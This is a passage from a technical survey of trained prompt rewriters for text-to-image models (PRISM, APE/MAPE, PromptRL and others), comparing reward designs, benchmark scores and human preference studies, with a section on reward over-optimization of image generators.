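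Fine-tuning on examples from the larger VILA raised the model's agreement with human choices in the Pick-a-Pic test from 48.0% to 66.1%. A round of DPO, the self-improvement step, raised it only to 66.4%.

The rewrites raised the aesthetic score on BeautifulPrompt's test prompts from 5.50 to 5.95 after fine-tuning and to 6.59 after DPO, slightly above BeautifulPrompt's 6.52. The CLIP score fell from 0.27 to 0.24, the same drop as BeautifulPrompt's. It fell even though the grade included relevance, and it fell further, to 0.22, when relevance was left out.

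But leaving out the aesthetic grade lowered the aesthetic score only to 6.49. The other two grades produced most of the gain on their own, much as PickScore alone had raised the aesthetic scores of NeuroPrompts' images.

Yang and colleagues report an aesthetic score of 6.57 on DiffusionDB prompts, compared with 6.26 for Promptist, and a CLIP score of 0.26 for both. The Promptist figures are identical to those Hao and colleagues published for their own 256 test prompts. NeuroPrompts' score in the same comparison, 6.27, also matches its published result, which came from a different set of 100,000 prompts. If Yang and colleagues copied these numbers rather than rerunning the systems, differences between the test prompts could explain part of the 0.3-point lead.

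### PRISM

Tang and colleagues also used one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to rewrite prompts and judge images, but they kept the judge fixed during reinforcement learning. The judge scores each image from 1 to 10 for semantic consistency, aesthetic quality and preference, and writes a short comment on each.

Despite the name "self-rewarding", the judge depends partly on the older scorers. Its training labels for aesthetics came from an automatic aesthetic score, and its labels for preference came from the average of ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2. For semantic consistency, another language model turned the prompt into yes-or-no questions, and a vision-language model answered them. A judge trained on these labels will probably repeat some of their errors.

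PRISM's main innovation is how it combines the three scores. A weighted sum lets a very pretty image make up for missing content, as Promptist's reward did. Tang and colleagues instead measure how far an image falls short of perfect scores. They convert each score rₖ to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculate the weighted shortfall dₖ = wₖ(1 − rₖ). The weights are 0.5 for semantics and 0.25 each for aesthetics and preference. Two rewards follow:

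R_ideal = 1 − √(Σ dₖ²) / √(Σ wₖ²)

R_worst = 1 − max(dₖ) / max(wₖ)

R_ideal depends on all three shortfalls but gives extra weight to large ones. R_worst, which the researchers call the Chebyshev reward, depends only on the largest. The final reward mixes R_ideal and R_worst. In this made-up example, image A is fairly good on every measure, while image B is beautiful but leaves something out.

| | Image A | Image B |
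|---|---|---|
| Semantic consistency | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Preference | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Weighted sum | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| R_ideal | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| R_worst | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The weighted sum gives the images equal scores, but both of the other rewards score image A higher. Tang and colleagues compared the rewards by training a version of PRISM with each. On TIFA, a benchmark that uses questions to check for requested details, the model scored 88.1 with the weighted sum and 91.4 with the mixture. The aesthetic score and PickScore stayed practically the same, so changing the reward formula improved accuracy without making the images look worse.

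Tang and colleagues trained with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits how much the probability of the whole rewrite can change, rather than the probability of each token.

The next table compares PRISM with Promptist on BeautifulPrompt's test prompts, using Stable Diffusion 3.5.

| Rewriter | CLIP score | Aesthetic score | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.282 | 6.11 | 21.22 | 0.276 | 0.989 |
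| Promptist | 0.283 | 6.26 | 21.51 | 0.281 | 1.019 |
| PRISM, fine-tuning only | 0.280 | 6.20 | 22.15 | 0.297 | 1.201 |
| PRISM, full | 0.291 | 6.31 | 22.46 | 0.302 | 1.218 |

PRISM leads by only 0.04 in aesthetic score but by 0.95 in PickScore, which by the usual formula would mean people choose PRISM's image about 72% of the time. However, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward all helped train PRISM's judge, so they aren't independent measures of PRISM's performance. Fine-tuning alone accounted for three-quarters of the gain in PickScore over the original prompts. Reinforcement learning made the larger difference to the CLIP score, which fell slightly after fine-tuning and then rose above its starting point.

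PRISM can also generate an image from the original prompt, comment on it, and use the comments to write a better prompt, which requires generating an extra image per request. The TIFA scores above come from this mode, in which accuracy rose from 76.1 with the original prompts to 91.4. Untrained Qwen3-VL-8B reached 87.5 in the same mode, so most of the improvement came from giving a capable model a first attempt to correct. Fine-tuning raised the score to 88.9, and reinforcement learning added the last 2.5 points.

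### APE

In *APE*, a project from NVIDIA and the University of Michigan, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether very small language models could optimize prompts. Their simpler system, SAPE, rewrites the prompt in one step. They trained it by GRPO on the sum of PickScore, CLIP score and HPSv2.1 (an update of HPSv2), without any accuracy checks. The table shows results with the Z-Image-turbo generator on DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts.

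| Rewriter | PickScore | CLIP score | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.05 | 0.283 | 0.300 | 5.37 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 22.23 | 0.252 | 0.280 | 5.62 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained | 23.18 | 0.281 | 0.313 | 5.48 | 1.19 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 22.91 | 0.272 | 0.302 | 5.56 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 23.05 | 0.277 | 0.305 | 5.50 | 1.04 |

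The untrained rewriters produced the images with the highest aesthetic scores and the worst match to the request. Training restored the match to nearly its level without a rewriter, but lost some of the aesthetic gain. For example, when the request was for a tennis racket underneath a traffic light, the rewriter described the racket as "directly above the light" before training and wrote that it "lies beneath" afterward.

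SAPE improves only slightly on plain prompts. The trained 0.6B model beat them by 0.13 in PickScore, a gap that predicts its images would be preferred 53% of the time. The 1.7B model only matched them. Aesthetic predictors would have ranked the untrained rewriters first, which is a strong argument against using these predictors as the main reward.

The more elaborate system, MAPE, divides the job among several models. A router picks which of ten aspects of the scene, such as objects, lighting and composition, need more detail. A rewriter fills in each aspect separately, and a composer combines the results into one prompt. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned MAPE on 10,000 examples from Gemini 3.1 Pro and then trained it with GDPO, a method that is useful when a judge checks a list of separate requirements.

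GRPO loses information when several rewards are added together. Suppose a judge checks two requirements, and one of two rewrites fails both. The totals are 0 and 1 if the other rewrite meets one requirement, and 0 and 2 if it meets both. GRPO's advantages are −1 and 1 in either case, so a rewrite that meets both requirements gets no larger advantage than one that meets only one.

GDPO normalizes each reward separately before adding them:

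Aᵢ = Σₖ wₖ · (rᵢₖ − mean of reward k) / standard deviation of reward k

With equal weights of 1, the better rewrite now gets an advantage of 1 for meeting one requirement and 2 for meeting both. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch but keeps that ratio. Separate normalization also stops a reward with a wide range, such as PickScore, from outweighing one with a narrow range, such as HPSv2. Liu and colleagues describe the same idea in Multi-GRPO, a method for training image generators.

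Huang and colleagues tested MAPE on UniGenBench, which uses a vision-language model to check each requirement in the prompt. These are the percentages for Z-Image-turbo as they added each part of the system, using Qwen3-4B.

| Rewriter | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 81.7 |
| One step, untrained | 72.2 | 80.8 |
| Several steps, untrained | 77.2 | 82.9 |
| Several steps, fine-tuned | 82.3 | 85.0 |
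| Full MAPE, with reinforcement learning | 83.6 | 85.1 |

On short prompts, dividing the work added about five points and fine-tuning added about five more, while reinforcement learning added just over one. The pattern was similar with the other generators. Across four generators and two sizes of rewriter, reinforcement learning added between 0.7 and 1.9 points on short prompts. On long prompts, its effect ranged from a loss of 1.0 to a gain of 0.9. In RePrompt, by contrast, reinforcement learning supplied most of the improvement. But MAPE's fine-tuning examples came from a much stronger model, and its reinforcement learning lasted only 30 steps.

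Reinforcement learning also changed the length of the prompts to suit each generator. The rewrites for Z-Image-turbo ended up longer than those for FLUX.2-klein-4B.

Rewriting a prompt can make images much less accurate. With FLUX.2-klein-9B, rewriting short prompts with the untrained Qwen3-4B lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 47.8%, while using MAPE instead raised it to 84.6%. On long prompts, even MAPE scored 86.4%, below the 87.9% for the original prompts. Users who write detailed prompts may therefore do better without a rewriter.

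### Training the rewriter and the generator together

All these systems leave the generator unchanged, but many researchers have instead applied reinforcement learning to the generator. Liu and colleagues count more than 200 papers since mid-2025 that build on one such method, Flow-GRPO, which they credit with raising GenEval accuracy from 63% to 95%.

A generator trained this way may no longer work well with a rewriter. In *PromptRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an untrained vision-language model rewrite the prompts for three generators. Ordinary Stable Diffusion 3 improved from 0.58 to 0.63 on GenEval, but a generator trained with Flow-GRPO fell from 0.92 to 0.81, and one trained with another method, DiffusionNFT, fell from 0.88 to 0.77. The researchers conclude that the two generators that got worse had overfit to the phrasing of their training prompts, so they did worse on rewrites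 that kept the meaning but changed the wording.

PromptRL trains the prompt rewriter and the image generator together. For each user prompt, the 3-billion-parameter rewriter produces several versions. The generator, FLUX.1-dev, draws images from these and some from the original wording. The training program scores all the images and normalizes the scores as one group. The generator learns from every image, while the rewriter learns only from those made with its own prompts. A rewrite therefore has to beat a group average that includes images from the original wording, which discourages rewrites that lower the score.

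The two models share scores but not gradients, so the training treats the step between them just as earlier rewriters did.

The varied wording also helps the generator. Reinforcement learning needs different outcomes to compare, and newer generators tend to produce nearly the same image every time they are given the same prompt. Wang and colleagues used a version of CLIP to measure the similarity of images from one prompt. In their examples, similarity was 0.58 to 0.72 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.92 to 0.93 for FLUX.1-dev. Rewriting the prompt lowered FLUX's similarity to about 0.85. They report that joint training needed less than half as many images as training the generator alone.

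PromptRL uses rewards for GenEval accuracy, legible text and PickScore, but assigns only one of them to each training prompt. This avoids having to choose weights for adding scores on different scales. The drawback is that when a prompt is scored only for legible text, the models are not rewarded for making the picture attractive.

PromptRL reports a GenEval score of 0.97 and calls RePrompt's rise from 0.66 to 0.76 modest by comparison. But PromptRL's reward included GenEval's own checks, while RePrompt trained only on prompts similar to GenEval's. Since Flow-GRPO reached 0.92 without a rewriter, most of PromptRL's advantage probably comes from retraining the generator, which users of a commercial service can't do.

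### Style keywords in the newer rewrites

Some of the rewrites that these teams published still contain style keywords. Yang and colleagues' model turned "Astronaut rides horse" into a character portrait "trending on artstation, cinema 4d, egsociety", with "8 k resolution" at the end. Its rewrite for two colliding galaxies also mentions ArtStation. These keywords, including the space in "8 k", probably come from BeautifulPrompt's pairs, which supplied the model's fine-tuning examples.

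Some of PRISM's example prompts contain stock aesthetic phrases, while another leaves one out. Its prompt for a futuristic city ends with "photorealistic, 8k, highly detailed, octane render, volumetric fog, neon accents", and its prompt for a quiet mountain lake includes "8k detail". But when a user asked for "an anthropomorphic bag of trash, trending on artstation", PRISM dropped "trending on artstation" and described a cartoon character with a friendly face. Tang and colleagues took 10,000 training pairs from BeautifulPrompt and made others by shortening detailed prompts. In a quarter of those cases, they deleted words such as "masterpiece", "octane render" and "artstation", and the model learned to put them back.

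The systems that learned from larger language models mostly describe the style in sentences. Tencent told Gemini to end each rewrite with a statement of the style, and to assume photography if the user hadn't named a style and photography suited the subject. A request for a wet roof, for example, would normally get a photograph. This default should reduce the bias toward digital painting that Promptist picked up from Lexica.

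APE shows the contrast most clearly. In all six of the paper's opening examples, untrained Qwen3-4B ended its prompt with "Ultra HD, 4K, cinematic composition", even for a poster in the flat, geometric Memphis style. It also left out the matching pajamas of a sleeping father and son, and the words that a user wanted on an astronaut's helmet. MAPE included both details and described fabric, lighting and pose in several sentences, without a list of keywords. But it made a new mistake with a dog that was supposed to have a watermelon body, turning the head into watermelon too.

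MAPE's written instructions tell the composer to leave out tags such as "8K", "masterpiece" and "best quality", so reinforcement learning may not be what removed them.

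## What people preferred when asked

In studies of Promptist, BeautifulPrompt and the self-rewarding rewriter of 2025, people compared images from the rewritten prompts with images from other prompts. They preferred the images from the rewritten prompts more often in all three studies, but the margins are modest or uncertain.

| System | Year | Judges | Prompts | Question | Compared with | Result |
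|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptist | 2022 | 3 annotators | Not stated | Rank two groups of images | User prompts | Generally preferred |
| Promptist | 2022 | 3 annotators | Not stated | Rank two groups of images | Human-engineered prompts | Preferred by a smaller margin |
| BeautifulPrompt | 2023 | 10 experts | 200 | Pick the most desirable image | Every baseline, including MagicPrompt and ChatGPT | Won over 57% each time |
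| Self-rewarding rewriter | 2025 | 20 volunteers | Not stated | Pick the more appealing of two images | User prompts | Preferred |
| Self-rewarding rewriter | 2025 | 20 volunteers | Not stated | Pick the more appealing of two images | The same model after fine-tuning only | Won about 55% |

In Hao and colleagues' evaluation of Promptist, annotators preferred the rewrites both for prompts by Stable Diffusion users and for ordinary photo captions. Only the users' prompts had engineered versions to compare with. The paper shows the results as colored bars and gives no percentages in the text.

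Engineered prompts are harder to beat than user prompts because, like Promptist's prompts, they contain style keywords. The aesthetic predictor ranked the three kinds of prompt in the same order as the annotators. On DiffusionDB, Promptist's prompts scored 0.79 points higher than user prompts and 0.39 points higher than engineered prompts.

### Judges and questions

Each team tested its own rewriter, so people with an interest in the result chose the prompts, the question and the competitors. Tang and colleagues independently reran Promptist and BeautifulPrompt in 2026, but compared them by automatic scores. Yang and colleagues also used scores to compare their self-rewarding rewriter with both systems. They report human evaluation results only for user prompts and their own fine-tuned model.

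BeautifulPrompt's experts saw the original request, so they could weigh how good an image looked against how well it matched the request. The word "desirable" left each expert to decide how to balance the two. Promptist's annotators ranked images by preference, but the caption to the results describes the winners as "more aesthetically pleasing". Yang and colleagues' volunteers chose the image they found more appealing. Neither of the last two papers specifies whether the judges saw the request.

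A judge who sees only two pictures can't tell when one leaves out something the user wanted. BeautifulPrompt lost about one in five requested details in the VisualPrompter tests with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The experts knew the request and still favored its images, possibly because their test prompts averaged only 36.7 characters, or about six or seven words, and so had few details to lose. Their preference may not hold for longer requests.

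None of the judges had written the prompts, so they could say which picture they liked, but not whether the user had wanted a digital painting or a photograph. PickScore's training data is better in this respect because the website's users judged images for their own prompts.

The studies also handled ties differently. Promptist's annotators could call two groups of images equally pleasing, and Cao and colleagues recorded wins, losses and ties for BeautifulPrompt. Yang and colleagues told volunteers to pick one image. These rules affect what a win rate means. If BeautifulPrompt had a 57% win rate and its experts declared a tie in 10% of comparisons, it would have lost 33% of all comparisons and won 63% of those with a winner. Without ties, it would have lost 43%.

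None of the three studies reports a comparison with a fixed suffix. In the 2022 keyword search, crowd workers preferred images made with a good fixed list of keywords to images made without keywords. People could therefore prefer a rewriter's images to those from plain prompts because the rewriter adds keywords, rather than because it chooses them for each request.

A direct test of a rewriter against a good fixed suffix would need far fewer judgments than the almost 600,000 collected for the keyword search. If people preferred the rewriter's images 55% of the time, about 780 independent judgments would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

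### The margin of error

A 57% win rate on 200 prompts is only just distinguishable from an even split. If each prompt contributes one independent judgment, the calculation is:

standard error = √(0.57 × 0.43 / 200) ≈ 0.035

95% interval = 0.57 ± 1.96 × 0.035 ≈ 0.501 to 0.639

The true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50.1% to 63.9%. If the experts recorded any ties, two equally preferred methods would each win less than 50% of the time, so the evidence for BeautifulPrompt would be somewhat stronger. The paper also reports "over 57%" for every comparison, so 57% describes its weakest result.

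If all ten experts judged every prompt, there were 2,000 judgments in each comparison. Treating them all as independent would narrow the interval to between 54.8% and 59.2%, but that would be too optimistic. Ten people judging the same pair of images tend to agree, especially if one image is plainly bad. A standard correction divides the number of judgments by

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where m is the number of judges per prompt and ρ is the correlation between their answers. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.3, chosen here only as an example, the 2,000 judgments are worth about 540 independent ones. The interval becomes 52.8% to 61.2%.

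These intervals cover uncertainty about the prompts, but not the chance that ten other experts would have different tastes. That chance is a greater concern for Promptist, which had only three annotators.

Yang and colleagues don't state how many judgments their 55% is based on, so a 95% interval can't be calculated. For the interval to just exclude 50%, they would have needed about 380 independent judgments, or 19 from each volunteer.

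### A human test of reinforcement learning

Yang and colleagues' comparison with their fine-tuned model is especially useful because both versions learned from the same examples of engineered prompts and differ only in the reinforcement learning stage.

On BeautifulPrompt's test prompts, that stage raised the aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.59, a large improvement on this scale. But the volunteers chose the final model's image only about 55% of the time.

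PickScore rose from 20.79 to 20.86, which predicts a win rate of about 52%, closer to the human result. The next table shows the same comparison for BeautifulPrompt's two named competitors. The table's scores are averages over all 2,000 test prompts, while the experts judged 200 of them.

| Comparison | Aesthetic gain | PickScore gain | Win rate predicted by PickScore | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
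| Self-rewarding rewriter against its fine-tuned version | 0.64 | 0.07 | 52% | About 55% |
| BeautifulPrompt against ChatGPT | 0.60 | 0.11 | 53% | Over 57% |
| BeautifulPrompt against MagicPrompt | 0.73 | 0.73 | 67% | Over 57% |

People may have liked the rewrites slightly more than PickScore predicted in the first two comparisons, but the samples are too small to be sure. The prediction can't be tested against the third row because "over 57%" could mean 58% or 75%. In the first row, people were almost evenly split despite an aesthetic gain of more than half a point.

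When Yang and colleagues removed the part of the model's reward that estimated how much people would like an image, the aesthetic score stayed at 6.59, but PickScore fell from 20.86 to 20.73. Images from the original prompts scored 5.50 for aesthetics and 20.74 on PickScore, so this version gained more than a full aesthetic point without any gain in predicted preference.

### Scores in place of people

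The evaluations of NeuroPrompts, Prompt Auto-Editing and PRISM rely on automatic scores. Toloka collected people's choices before it trained its rewriter by reinforcement learning, so those choices don't measure the finished system.

The NeuroPrompts demonstration program by Rosenman and colleagues can show the images from the original and rewritten prompts side by side, with a PickScore and an aesthetic score for each. They did not run a human study with it, but they could have compared the prompts directly by recording which image users chose to keep.

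Mo and colleagues write that Prompt Auto-Editing can "greatly improve human preference", but they measure preference with PickScore. Their main results also count ties as successes, and they used the same starting noise for every method, so a rewriter that returned each prompt unchanged would produce identical images and score 100%.

When Mo and colleagues tested different reward settings, they counted only strict improvements, so a rewriter that left every prompt unchanged would score zero. By this measure, the fine-tuned model improved PickScore on 53.8% of DiffusionDB validation prompts, and the version trained by reinforcement learning did so on 57.8%. With only 500 prompts in the validation set, chance could explain the four-point difference.

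The training labels for PRISM's "preference alignment" grade also come from models. Tang and colleagues split the averaged preference scores into ten equal-sized groups to get grades from 1 to 10, and another model wrote the accompanying comments on naturalness and attractiveness.

When automatic scores disagree, they can't show which rewriter people would prefer. In Tang and colleagues' test with Stable Diffusion 3.5, the aesthetic scores were 6.29 for BeautifulPrompt, 6.26 for Promptist and 6.22 for NeuroPrompts. PickScore reversed that order, with scores of 21.09, 21.51 and 22.20 respectively. NeuroPrompts had trained on PickScore alone, so its lead on that measure is not independent evidence that people like its images best.

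The disagreement was sharper with FLUX.2-klein. NeuroPrompts raised PickScore from 20.78 to 21.95, which predicts that people would choose its images over those from the original prompts about 76% of the time. But HPSv2 fell from 0.274 to 0.270, which predicts a slight preference for the images from the original prompts. Both scorers were trained on human choices, and the obvious way to find out which is right here is to have people compare the images.

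### How far scores agree with people

The best scorer matched about two-thirds of human choices on the ImageReward test, and the aesthetic predictor matched 57%. An imperfect scorer can still rank two rewriters correctly if its errors are random.

Suppose people prefer rewriter A to rewriter B 60% of the time, and a scorer matches 65% of their choices whichever image they pick. The scorer will favor A in

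0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.53

or 53% of pairs. The advantage looks smaller than it is, but its direction is right. With a scorer that matches only 57% of choices, it shrinks to 51.4%. Over 100,000 prompts, the number in the NeuroPrompts test, even 51.4% would stand out clearly from an even split.

Testing on more prompts doesn't help if the scorer's errors favor one rewriter, for instance because the scorer overrates the digital paintings that the rewriter's keywords produce. Training a rewriter on the scorer encourages such errors.

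Hong and colleagues looked for one such weakness in their 2026 study of reward over-optimization, which they call reward hacking. The table gives the full counts for their 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, and people had found an obvious flaw in only one of them. A scorer was correct if it scored the image without the flaw higher, and the accuracy column counts a tie as half correct.

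| Scorer | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Grounding DINO is an object detector, and UnifiedReward is a vision-language model trained to grade images. ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' own scorer.

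The aesthetic predictor did worse than guessing, and chance is an unlikely explanation because the 95% interval for its accuracy is about 35% to 48%. Perhaps the flawed images tended to be more colorful or elaborate, though we can't tell from the counts. HPSv2's result is compatible with random guessing. It scored the flawed image higher in all four pairs that Hong and colleagues print as examples, so those examples make it look worse than it was over the full set.

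UnifiedReward tied on nearly half of the pairs and was right on 78% of the rest. In training, a tie gives the model nothing to learn from, while a wrong score encourages the flaw it should have penalized.

This test shows that the aesthetic predictor and HPSv2 are poor at detecting obvious flaws, but it doesn't measure overall preference. The human labels mark which images are flawed, not which ones people liked better, and someone might choose a striking picture with a small distortion over a dull one without any. The test also leaves out PickScore, the reward for NeuroPrompts.

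### Training a generator on these scores

Hong and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train two sizes of Janus-Pro, an openly released image generator. The four reward settings were HPSv2, Grounding DINO, both together, and ORM, a model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. They tracked the rewards and several other scores over about 3,000 training steps.

In general, training on a reward raised the scores most similar to it and lowered others. Training on HPSv2 raised the aesthetic score but lowered match to the prompt, and training on Grounding DINO and ORM had the opposite effect. PickScore didn't rise consistently in any setting. Hong and colleagues plotted the smaller generator's HPSv2 run only up to step 1,200 because its scores collapsed soon afterward.

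The images also had visible problems. Training on HPSv2 led to vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colors, while Grounding DINO and ORM led to simpler scenes centered on the requested objects. Distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and merged bodies appeared under all four settings, and one image showed a human body with a bear's head.

ArtifactReward is meant to discourage such flaws. It prompts a vision-language model to answer whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and the score is the probability of "no" relative to "yes". A program improved the question's wording in response to the model's mistakes. One resulting version includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The 80% accuracy may be somewhat too high, because the team developed the question using about 200 examples of the same kind.

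The table shows results on WISE, a benchmark in which OpenAI's GPT-4o grades images for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. The object reward comes from Grounding DINO.

| Generator and added reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Janus-Pro-1B** | | | |
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| HPSv2 and object reward | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 |
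| HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| **Janus-Pro-7B** | | | |
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPSv2 and object reward | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

The larger generator's results support the researchers' account of reward hacking. Training on HPSv2 made its images prettier but less realistic and slightly less faithful to the prompt. With the same reward, the smaller generator improved on all three measures. Its images may have had more saturated colors and distorted objects, but GPT-4o graded them as more realistic than the original generator's.

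Adding the object reward to HPSv2 improved all three grades for both generators compared with no training. Adding ArtifactReward instead increased realism much more but somewhat reduced aesthetic quality. Rewarding several qualities therefore seems to limit the harm training does to images, although Hong and colleagues still found unrealistic colors and shapes in images produced after training on HPSv2 and the object reward.

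These grades come from a model, as do those on the study's second benchmark. One AI judge rated the larger generator's images less realistic after HPSv2 training, which is weaker evidence than a loss in a blind comparison by people.

### What a rewriter can exploit

The collapse that Hong and colleagues saw after step 1,200 doesn't apply directly to prompt rewriters, which leave the generator's weights unchanged. If a rewriter goes wrong, the user can go back to the original prompt and get the same images as before.

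The scorers' blind spots carry over to the rewriter because they affect which wording training reinforces. The rewriter can add "vibrant colors" to a prompt, though it can't train the generator to over-saturate its colors. It can also add "intricate" or "highly detailed", which may lead the generator to draw more small objects, giving it more chances to draw one badly.

Suppose a keyword raises the average aesthetic score by 0.2 points but also increases the share of images with deformed hands from 10% to 20%. Promptist's reward would probably still be higher with the keyword, because the aesthetic predictor detects such flaws poorly and the CLIP score might hardly change while the right objects are still in the picture. Researchers could replace these invented numbers with real ones by generating images from the same starting noise with and without the keyword and having people mark the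 flaws.

Details that a rewriter drops from the prompt can also go missing from the image, as happened with BeautifulPrompt, and PromptEnhancer's list of requirements targets that problem. Malformed hands are harder to fix because a rewriter can reduce them only if some wordings lead the generator to draw fewer of them.
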